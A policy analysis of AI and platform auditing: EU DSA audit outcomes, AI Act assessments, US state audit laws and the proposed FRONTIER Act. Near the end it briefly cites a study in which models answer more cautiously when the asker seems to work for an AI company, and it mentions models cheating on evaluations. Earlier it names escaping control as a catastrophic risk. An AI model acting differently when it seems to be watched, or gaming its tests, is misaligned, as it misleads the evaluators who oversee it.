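Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is much clearer about who needs an audit, because the European Commission designates the platforms and search engines it applies to. Each must pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report. OpenAI will have to do the same for ChatGPT now that the Commission has designated it. Each audit covers all the service's main duties under the Act, from telling users why it removed a post to assessing "systemic risks" such as harm to elections.

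The company chooses its own auditor, but cannot keep the same one for more than ten years in a row. It must give the auditor access to its data and premises and answer questions about its algorithms. For each duty, the auditor gives one of three opinions:

- **Positive:** the auditor has reasonable assurance that the company complied.
- **Positive with comments:** the company complied, but the auditor recommends improvements.
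- **Negative:** the company did not comply. The auditor recommends how to fix the problem and by when.

The company then has a month to adopt the recommendations, or to explain why it won't and what it will do instead. An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion must say so and explain why.

Three of the big four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the 19 audits in the first round, which companies published in late 2024. The second round followed a year later. The table uses figures from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), which covers the firm's own audits as well as its competitors'.

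| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions look much worse than the individual ones because failing a single duty normally makes the overall opinion negative. In 2025, only Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive opinion.

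The fall in negative opinions from 11% to 6% is encouraging, but the percentages for individual duties exclude those on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If an auditor gives a negative opinion on a duty one year and reaches no conclusion the next, the figures improve even if the company has changed nothing.

Auditors were toughest where the law sets a specific task. For example, platforms must respond promptly to people who report illegal content and tell them how to challenge the decision. In 2025, 43% of the audits found that the platform had failed to do this. These findings are useful because a user who gets no reply after reporting a threat cannot easily tell whether the platform treats everyone this way.

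Auditors were much more lenient on systemic risks, where the law is vague. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, read all 19 reports from the first round and found that auditors mostly checked whether a platform had documented a process. For example, a platform must assess systemic risks before launching a feature that is likely to have a critical effect on them. At least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this. They did not say whether any particular feature required an assessment, because they would have had to decide what counts as critical.

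Even on narrower duties, auditors did not apply the same test. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms on the duty to let influencers declare paid content. All eight passed, though their auditors seemed to understand the duty differently and tested it with varying rigour. DSA Observatory's earlier article, *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), criticised auditors for limited testing and for a surprising reluctance to test recommender systems, the algorithms that decide what each user sees. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) found significant problems in how the first 19 audits verified platforms' transparency.

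### X changes its auditor

The accounting firms' industry group, the European Contact Group, advised auditors that in many cases they should not give an opinion on a duty if the Commission is already investigating the company over it, because the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor has not seen. In the first round, the auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok withheld opinions on systemic risk for this reason. Albert suspects that the accounting firms also fear liability if the Commission later disagrees with them.

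The stated reason is unconvincing because every auditor's opinion rests on the evidence they have seen. The practice also means that auditors give no judgement in the cases where the Commission already suspects a violation.

FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, ignored this advice. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems, content moderation and advertising contributed to systemic risks. X said it had a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data, but did not produce it. FTI also objected that X counted its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy only as a way to reduce risk. Under that policy, X leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people, and leaving them up may also add to risk. No other auditor in that round gave a negative opinion on systemic risk.

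X refused to adopt FTI's recommendations on these duties, saying that the law was uncertain and the Commission might disagree. It then hired BDO, a member of the industry group. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation and no negative opinion on any other duty. Its overall opinion was still negative, which KPMG attributes to the number of open investigations.

Companies can have good reasons to change auditors, and AliExpress changed its auditor too. But X followed the law at every step, and the law allowed it to reject the findings, as long as it gave reasons, and to replace the firm that made them. Letting a company choose its auditor creates this risk. The ten-year limit doesn't address it because it only prevents companies from keeping an auditor too long.

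### Auditors' findings and the Commission's decisions

By January 2026, the Commission had sent 58 requests for information under the DSA and opened 15 investigations, by KPMG's count. Five of the investigations had led to preliminary findings. Three had ended, two with binding commitments from the company and one with a fine. Auditors had given negative overall opinions to most of the services they examined. They therefore report violations far more often than the Commission punishes them, but many of the violations are small enough that a regulator would sensibly leave the company to fix them.

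More worryingly, the Commission and the auditors seem to concentrate on different duties. The Commission asked most often about systemic risk, then about recommender systems. In 2025, auditors gave no negative opinions on recommender systems, and they criticized content moderation most often.

The audits can be compared more closely with the Commission's findings on the duty to give researchers access to data. Auditors gave no negative opinions on this duty in 2025 either. Yet that year the Commission made preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok over access to public data, and in December it fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties, including this one. The auditors did not necessarily examine and approve the same evidence. KPMG says that the auditors did limited testing and that open investigations restricted what they would conclude. But someone who relied on the audits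 alone would have missed one of the Commission's main complaints.

FTI's findings on systemic risk might have been a better test of an auditor's judgement, but when Albert wrote in December 2025, the Commission had not yet decided whether X had broken its duties in that area.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's high-risk systems include those used in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing. Before selling one, the provider needs a "conformity assessment" to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most stand-alone systems, including hiring tools, the provider does the assessment itself, checking its own quality management and technical documents and declaring that the system complies. The Act requires a hiring tool to be accurate enough for its purpose but lets the provider judge whether it is, whereas New York requires an outsider to measure the tool but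 sets no pass mark.

Some systems must be assessed by a "notified body", an independent organisation that a national authority has approved. This applies to AI in products that already require an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. Providers of systems that identify people by their faces may assess themselves only if they follow harmonised European standards in full. These standards are late, and if they are still missing when the rules take effect, these providers will need outside assessment. For systems used by police or immigration authorities, a public authority does the assessment instead of a notified body.

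A notified body can see much more than a New York bias auditor usually does. It gets full access to the training and test data, and on request can examine the trained model and its parameters and run its own tests. Its certificates last up to five years, and a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. Vendors of hiring systems assess their own products without a notified body.

The EU's duties on high-risk AI systems have produced no results to judge yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, postponed them. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

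| System | Who assesses it | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool | The provider | From December 2027 |
| Remote face recognition | The provider if it follows harmonised standards, otherwise a notified body | From December 2027 |
| AI in a product that needs outside safety assessment | Usually a notified body | From August 2028 |
| The most capable general-purpose models | The developer, with outside evaluators under the Code of Practice | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

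### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, but does not require an outsider to take part. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, agree to test their models themselves and to have qualified, independent external evaluators test them too.

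A developer can do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. The second is when the developer has searched early and in good faith, for instance with a public call for applicants, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

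The exceptions are reasonable. Repeating every test on a slightly smaller version of a model that evaluators had just examined would waste their scarce time, and a developer cannot hire qualified evaluators if there are none. But the developer is the first to judge whether its models are similar enough and whether an applicant is qualified. New York's experience is a reason to watch how often companies decide that an exception applies to them. The Commission is in a better position to do this than the city was, because developers must report to it on how they assessed each model, and it can question their reasons.

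The Code is also voluntary. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A developer that doesn't sign must still show the Commission that it meets the Act's requirements, but it can propose another way to do so.

### Where civil society fits in

*Addressing the regulatory gap*, by David Hartmann and colleagues, argues that these European laws leave out the auditors who have most often uncovered harm. Journalists found that Rotterdam's system for detecting welfare fraud was biased against immigrants, and academics exposed flaws in an Austrian algorithm for classifying job-seekers. Both groups examined how the systems affected people, whereas a company's own staff or hired auditor mainly checks that the company has followed the rules and limited its liability.

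The DSA gives outside auditors partial access, but its right to platforms' private data excludes most journalists and many campaign groups. The AI Act gives no comparable right even to academics. Hartmann and colleagues want the EU to open platforms' data to campaigners and investigative journalists, and to give outside auditors access to at least the high-risk systems under the AI Act.

EU legislators believed that providers are best placed to assess the complex systems they built. This is a fair argument for having the provider do the first assessment, since it has the data, the engineers and the power to change the design. Outside access also has drawbacks. A small hiring vendor might struggle to answer requests from dozens of groups, and applicants' records are private.

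However, a provider that knows its system well may not be willing to report its faults. It may not even know about the worst ones, because a hiring vendor doesn't necessarily learn what happens to applicants at each employer that uses its tool. Giving approved outsiders secure access, as under the DSA, could deal with much of the privacy problem while leaving the first assessment to the provider. Signatories to the Code of Practice already agree to give some independent evaluators free access to general-purpose models after release. But the developer selects the evaluators, and the commitment does not cover hiring tools or welfare systems like the ones in Rotterdam and Austria.

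## The audit laws and bills of 2026

Three US states passed laws on independent AI audits in 2026. Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest frontier developers but has no system for approving the auditors. California created a register of auditors but does not require any developer to hire one. Virginia ordered a study. A bill in Congress, which has not passed, would go further by having licensed outsiders judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. The state laws require no audits until 2028, so for now their wording is the only basis for judging them.

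### Illinois requires a yearly audit

The audit duty in Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including later fine-tuning, and that, with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. The Act concerns only catastrophic risk, so it does not cover harms such as bias in a hiring tool. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert help with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

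From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must publish and follow a frontier AI framework that sets out how it will assess and limit catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company identifies dangerous abilities, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards.

The company must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on the same date or 90 days after it first qualifies. The auditor checks whether the company has followed its framework and met related duties, such as publishing a report with each new model. Because the framework and audit duties begin together, the first auditors may have only a short record to examine, though California already requires large developers to publish frameworks.

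Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the results. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts on the safety of frontier models. No official has to confirm this before the audit begins, and the developer chooses the auditor, as the ordinary plants did in Gujarat. The Act doesn't expressly stop a firm from auditing controls it helped to design. It also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count.

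The developer must show the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it publishes under the Act. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. These are sensible precautions against leaks, but an auditor without notes would find it harder to defend a disputed finding. The Act doesn't mention staff interviews or access to the models. An auditor could argue that both are reasonably necessary, but "materials" most naturally means documents.

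The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also name the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe their methods and the information they reviewed. The lead auditor signs it. These details would help a reader tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, unless the developer redacts them.

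### Who sees the full report

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. Both can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

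Nothing in the Act requires the developer to give the state the full report. The Act does exempt "any unredacted version" in the officials' possession from freedom-of-information requests, which would protect a full copy if they obtained one.

If an auditor finds that a company skipped its own biological-weapons test before releasing a model, the company may redact the details if necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. It must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns permit, but the Act creates no procedure for an official to compare the redacted copy with the original. The attorney general might be able to obtain the full report in a lawsuit, but would first need enough evidence to sue.

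Only the attorney general can enforce these duties in court. A company that fails to have an audit, breaks its own framework or makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit at the second of their four assurance levels would cost $1 million or more, so a company might save money by skipping its first audit and paying the penalty. It would still risk bad publicity and a higher penalty the next time. The Illinois General Assembly set no penalty for an auditor who does a poor job.

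### California regulates auditors first

Two AI bills became law in California on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, expressly does not require anyone to hire an auditor. The CBS News headline about the two laws, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, is therefore misleading.

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency must develop criteria for their competence and independence, and procedures for suspending those that misrepresent their work or have conflicts of interest or cybersecurity lapses. An IVO can accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend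 on the result.

The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards. The engineers know which tests are practical, but their employers benefit from lenient standards. The agency will report the groups' findings to the legislature.

A developer might volunteer for an audit because it could help in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, evidence that an auditor followed a standard identified under SB 813 will be relevant but not conclusive. The law does not, however, give the public a right to see the audit.

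Under an earlier, stronger draft, a new commission would have published both minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for systems that went well beyond the minimum, according to a California State Assembly description. The final law drops the commission and leaves the agency to work out the criteria.

The second law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the same agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. An academic who tests what a public chatbot says would probably not need to register.

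To register, an auditor submits its business details, any certifications, a description of its services and a standard operating procedure. The law doesn't require an examination or a trial audit, so registration is closer to a business directory with rules attached than to licensing. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article from an advocacy group that testified on the California bills, calls it a licensing process.

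Some of those rules are stricter than Illinois's. Auditors may not evaluate their own work, or assign anyone to the audit who helped run the audited activity for the company in the previous 12 months. They may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft would have barred them from joining it for a year afterwards. The report must disclose gaps in the evidence or access, and the auditor must keep the supporting documents for ten years. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register.

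Licensed accountants satisfy the rules on independence and report contents if they follow their own profession's standards. This avoids giving them two sets of ethical rules. The state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them, but those accounting standards may not help it decide whether an accountant understood a test for dangerous AI abilities.

The auditor gives the report to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it. The register will open a year after the Illinois audits begin. An auditor who checks compliance only with the Illinois Act won't have to join the register.

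### Virginia studies licensing

Virginia began with a more ambitious bill, HB 797. According to VPAP (2026), which tracks Virginia politics, the original bill would have had a state technology agency license IVOs, with advice from a new AI safety board. The enacted version instead requires a legislative commission to study whether a framework for IVOs is feasible (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts*, 2026). The commission must consider which risks can be measured, what standards exist and how much the framework would cost. It has to examine licensing only if it recommends going ahead with the framework. Its report was due by 1 November 2026. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study works as intended.

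New York has also enacted a law on frontier models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the New York, California and Illinois laws as oversight legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### Two reviews in the FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would create two separate outside reviews. An outsider would check each year whether a developer followed its own framework (a compliance audit), and a licensed IVO would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough (an adequacy assessment).

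Suppose a developer's framework requires it to test how well each new model can carry out cyberattacks, and to add extra safeguards if the model completes more than half the tasks. A new model completes 45%, and the developer releases it without the safeguards. A compliance auditor would confirm that the developer ran the test and applied its rule correctly. An IVO could ask why the limit was half, whether the tasks were too hard, and what a criminal could do with a model that completes 45% of them, and it could fail the developer even if the compliance auditor had passed it.

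Conversely, a developer with excellent safeguards might miss its framework's deadline for updating a document. It might then fail to get a clean compliance report, though the lapse would matter little to the IVO. Compliance audits are still useful because they discourage companies from making promises they don't intend to keep, and an outsider can answer most of the questions from records.

Both of the bill's reviews apply only to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, but their financial thresholds differ. The compliance audit covers developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending during the previous three years. The adequacy assessment covers those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending. The revenue and spending figures include affiliates. The table shows how these thresholds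 apply to four invented companies that have trained such a model.

| Revenue last year | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Illinois audit | Federal compliance audit | Federal adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600 million | $1.2 billion | $700 million | Yes | No | No |
| $100 million | $150 million | $4 billion | No | Yes | No |
| $3 billion | $4.5 billion | $20 billion | Yes | Yes | No |
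| $12 billion | $20 billion | $40 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third company avoids the adequacy assessment because of its revenue, despite spending $20 billion on AI. Revenue seems a poor measure of danger. A developer that kept its best model for internal use might earn little from it, but the model could still escape control or help someone build a weapon.

The federal compliance audit closely follows the Illinois one, with nearly the same rules on financial interests and report contents. It gives the auditor a clearer right of access, which covers "personnel" and "systems" as well as records. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so developers would have less freedom to write easy rules for themselves.

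The bill is unclear about whether the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post it would create, gets the full compliance report. One clause requires the developer to send the Under Secretary a redacted copy. Another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of any publication it redacts. The second clause probably entitles the Under Secretary to the full report, but Congress should remove the contradiction.

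### How the adequacy assessment would work

The IVO would have to report at least every six months but could choose to report more often. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't delay or soften a finished report before the government saw it. But the bill doesn't prohibit the IVO from showing the developer a draft, and the developer could press for changes then.

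The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it planned to fix any problems. The IVO would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the plan was adequate. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer would send the Under Secretary a summary of the findings that included the IVO's opinion. It would also publish a redacted report. The Under Secretary could examine the full version and decide whether the redactions were justified, a check that Illinois lacks.

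If new information invalidated an earlier conclusion, the IVO would have seven days to report this. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment, for instance to check another IVO's findings or to follow up on a serious incident. A developer that refused access to its staff, systems or records could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The threat of this penalty would give an IVO much more leverage than most of today's invited testers have.

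The bill does not itself require the developer to adopt the IVO's recommendations. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and be renewable, and breaking one could cost $10 million a day. For a lesser danger, the assessment would influence the developer mostly through publicity and pressure from officials.

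The bill gives the IVO a broad standard to judge against. Safeguards are acceptable if they are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. This is an improvement on a compliance audit because the developer doesn't write the standard. But the standard could permit a great deal of danger. Suppose a model promised $300 billion in benefits and had a 2% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. On a simple calculation, the expected loss would be $20 billion, so the model would pass even without a cheap safeguard that would halve the risk.

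That calculation also ignores who benefits and who suffers the losses, and nobody has reliable figures for it. To apply for a licence, each IVO would have to submit a plan with its own benchmarks and methods. The Under Secretary would take advice from expert panels on the plan, could approve it only if it was adequate, and would set minimum requirements for assessments. These decisions would probably matter more than the definition in the bill.

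### Losing a licence

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence on any of six grounds. These include a misleading plan, a serious failure to follow the plan, and a breach of the IVO's duties under the Act. The licence must also be revoked if the IVO loses its independence from the AI industry or if new technology makes its methods obsolete.

The remaining ground for revoking an IVO's licence is that a model it verified failed to achieve acceptable safeguards. The IVO keeps its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This gives IVOs a reason to report bad news, since one that overlooked a weakness to please a client could lose its whole business. But an IVO might protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make serious warnings harder to notice. The threat of revocation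 would also be weak if the Under Secretary was reluctant to close one of only two or three IVOs.

The developer would still hire its own IVO. The Commerce Department would write rules on conflicts of interest and require IVOs to disclose their funding sources. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would report every year on whether there were enough IVOs and how independent they were. This is more supervision than Illinois has, but it does not go as far as assigning IVOs at random or paying them from a pool.

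The bill also protects licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed. Someone injured could sue only for wilful misconduct, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. This may persuade more organisations to take on the work, but holding them accountable would depend largely on the Under Secretary's willingness to revoke licences.

A federal law looks unlikely. In September, MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, described federal legislation as stalled. In December, White wrote in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Congress seemed unable to compromise. Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and a member would have to reintroduce it.

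### Voluntary testing and a leaked draft

Without a statute, the federal government has relied on an executive order and a White House accord. The order, issued on 2 June, set up a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, and the accord followed on 29 September. Voluntary testing can begin quickly and gives government experts practice, but a developer can decline to take part, and a later president can revoke the order.

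In October, Politico published a confidential draft of Anthropic's own AI safety bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence. The government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, IVOs need a licence and the Secretary can issue a temporary order before any court hearing.

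Safety advocates criticised Anthropic's draft as weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The court requirement would protect developers from an official who acted on poor evidence or for political reasons, but it could delay action by days when a model was already causing harm.

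OpenAI's June blueprint also relies on yearly audits of whether a developer follows its own framework, with government testing to come later. Both companies therefore accept outside scrutiny in principle, but they have been less willing to let a government-licensed auditor decide whether their safeguards are adequate.

### California tries again

On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who also wrote AB 1405, introduced a much stronger California bill. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026) names two safety groups, Secure AI Project and Encode AI, as co-sponsors. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reports that the bill would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development.

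The bill, AB 1, would legally require the embedded evaluations that some developers began voluntarily in autumn 2026. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it would lower the threshold for a frontier model to 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the Illinois figure. It would also treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk and strengthen enforcement. Evaluators inside a company could notice a rushed decision or an unreported test that a yearly auditor would miss. They would also risk the cultural capture that critics see as a danger in the voluntary arrangements.

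California's attorney general is also a co-sponsor. Mowshowitz supports the bill, provided legislators fix some technical problems. He also quotes favourable comments from several OpenAI employees and from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who hoped that Google would support it. These are personal views, and a company's lobbyists may take a different position. California's legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, so the bill could change a lot.

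Mowshowitz also endorses a companion bill, SB 27, which would limit the share of computing power companies can devote to AI research and could limit how fast models improve. The bill goes well beyond auditing, though outside checks might help enforce such limits.

### Objections and replies

Some objections concern cost. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimate that an earlier version of the register would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees had to cover $5 million and 50 auditors registered, each would owe $100,000 a year, enough to drive out small nonprofits and independent specialists. Under the final law, fees may not exceed the reasonable cost of the scheme, but they don't have to cover all of it. California could reduce the burden on small auditors by charging them less or paying part of the cost from taxes.

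Auditors' fees are small compared with frontier developers' revenue. Brundage and colleagues' estimate of $300,000 to $600,000 for a basic audit is about 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the Illinois Act covers. An assessment costing $5 million a year would take about 0.3% of the average yearly revenue of the smallest company that would need an IVO under the FRONTIER Act. Staff time and delayed releases could cost more than the fees. The thresholds exempt small companies, which addresses most of some critics' concern that regulation protects large developers from smaller rivals, although AB 1 would lower one of the thresholds.

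The dispute over federal law is harder to settle. California's governor signed the state's new audit laws but, like major AI companies, wants national standards, MLex reported. A single law would spare developers from preparing several similar reports, and a state may struggle to assess risks to national security. The FRONTIER Act would therefore bar states from imposing new transparency, outside audit or incident reporting duties on developers where these relate to catastrophic risk.

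The bill would probably block the Illinois audit. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether it covers existing state laws, but the bill would stop states from enforcing such duties as well as adopting them. California's register might survive because its duties fall on auditors. New York City's hiring law would almost certainly survive, since it regulates employers and doesn't concern catastrophic risk.

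The bill would let state attorneys general sue developers that broke the federal rules and, if they opted in, receive reports. Its bar on state laws would take effect immediately, up to a year before the first federal compliance audit was due. The first IVO assessment could take longer still, because developers would have a year to hire an IVO after the government licensed one with enough capacity. If none qualified, there would be no adequacy assessments.

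The Illinois General Assembly found a better way to avoid duplication. The state can let developers comply with a federal law instead of its own, but only if the federal requirements for incident reports and outside audits are at least as strict.

The last objection is that there may be too few competent auditors. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that an earlier version of AB 1405 was "premature" because the field lacked objective standards for judging auditors. She warned that the register would lead to inconsistent or questionable audits and "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal, a site that covers public meetings. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition testified in favour of the bill, calling it "a good first step". He said registered auditors could give the public the same kind of confidence that audited accounts give businesses.

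Bennett had a good point. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is "notoriously difficult" to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. Registration doesn't solve this, and a customer might mistake a registration number for proof of skill. The final law partly addresses her concern by requiring auditors to disclose their methods and the limits of their work. It also postpones the register from 2027 to 2029, a year after the state must publish its criteria for IVOs. Illinois gave itself no such time to prepare to judge auditors, so developers there will be the first to decide which auditors are competent.

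The table compares the enacted state laws with the two reviews in the FRONTIER Act.

| Measure | Status | Who must undergo a review | What the reviewer judges | Who approves the reviewer | Who gets the full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from January 2028 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Whether the developer followed its framework and the Act's related duties | Nobody beyond the developer | The developer |
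| California SB 813 | Law, with criteria due by January 2028 | Nobody | The risks of an AI system, if a company chooses to hire an IVO | A state agency designates IVOs | Not specified |
| California AB 1405 | Law, with a register from January 2029 | Nobody, but auditors must register | Controls that a company needs to comply with state law | A state agency registers auditors without testing them | The company under audit |
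| Virginia HB 797 | Law, with a study due in November 2026 | Nobody | Nothing yet | The study considers licensing if it recommends a framework | Not applicable |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Bill | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Whether the developer followed its framework | Nobody beyond the developer | The developer and probably the Under Secretary |
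| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment | Bill | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Whether the framework and safeguards are good enough | The Under Secretary licenses IVOs | The developer and the Under Secretary, simultaneously |

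## Why the examiners work out of step

By 2028, a large AI developer could face an Illinois auditor, evaluators under the EU's code of practice, government testers, and consultants who work for its customers. These examiners currently seldom start from one another's findings, though doing so would save a great deal of effort and probably catch more problems.

### Different objects, different criteria

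AI auditors work out of step partly because they rarely study the same thing. Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024), in *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, interviewed 34 auditors at 23 organisations in seven countries. Ten of the organisations audited governance, meaning how a company develops and manages its AI. Five audited particular algorithms, four did both, and four sold software for checking AI systems. A governance auditor and an algorithm auditor could examine the same bank and write reports that share few facts.

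An audit's scope also depends on who hires the auditor. Data scientists, executives and risk managers all commissioned audits, and they often wanted different things. One auditor described companies with "three teams working in silos on these issues".

Auditors had no common criteria. When clients asked what a new regulation would require, one auditor answered, "I don't know, regulators don't know." Consultants typically wrote their own templates, and even those who started with a standard framework tended to change it for each client.

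The interviews took place in 2022, almost entirely with private firms, and the auditors were already beginning to converge on the EU's AI Act and the NIST framework. But newer research describes similar problems. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), which draws on a 2024 study by Ojewale and colleagues among others, finds that auditors still lack common metrics, procedures and training. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews research on audits of how the parts of an AI system work together, the kind of audit where coordination matters most. More than two-thirds of these audits divide the work among several parties, yet over half of the documents don't specify who the auditor is. Most of the documents are proposals, so the review mainly shows that researchers haven't settled who should do what.

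Two examiners may even put the same questions to the same model and see different behaviour. Krywko describes an August 2026 study by Transluce, a nonprofit lab, which varied who seemed to be asking. Models tended to answer more cautiously when that person seemed to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but they could lead a developer's staff and an outside evaluator to disagree without either making a mistake.

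### Yearly audits of fast-changing models

Researchers at METR measure a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) in t months. The table starts from 27 hours, the longest horizon the paper reports for a public model.

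| Time between audits | Growth in time horizon | A 27-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 33 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 48 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 86 hours |
| 12 months | 10 times | 272 hours |

An auditor who found that the best model could do about three days' work would find models doing nearly seven weeks' work a year later. Slow reporting makes this worse. Suppose an auditor tests a model every January and the developer publishes the report every May. Just before a new report comes out, readers are relying on tests that are 16 months old, and in 16 months the horizon grows about 22-fold.

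The trend may not continue. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons could be wrong by a factor of more than two. If the 3.6-month figure were off by 10%, horizons would still grow between eightfold and thirteenfold a year, which hardly changes the problem for auditors.

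METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a model that can do tasks ten times as long is not necessarily ten times as dangerous. A yearly audit may still suit things that change slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a release, or a hiring tool that its vendor rarely updates. But a yearly audit is a poor basis for saying that no model can yet carry out a particular kind of attack.

The tests go out of date too. METR's older set of tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. One auditor whom Schiff and colleagues interviewed returned to earlier clients and found that some of the systems were no longer in use and that the previous year's metrics were no longer good enough for the others.

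Testing more often would be hard with the present number of evaluators. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that one evaluation involves about 1,000 runs. In theory these take a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks because equipment fails, some tasks need fixing, and people have to check whether the model cheated. METR also skips some releases. At one point in 2026 it had no time horizons for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3.

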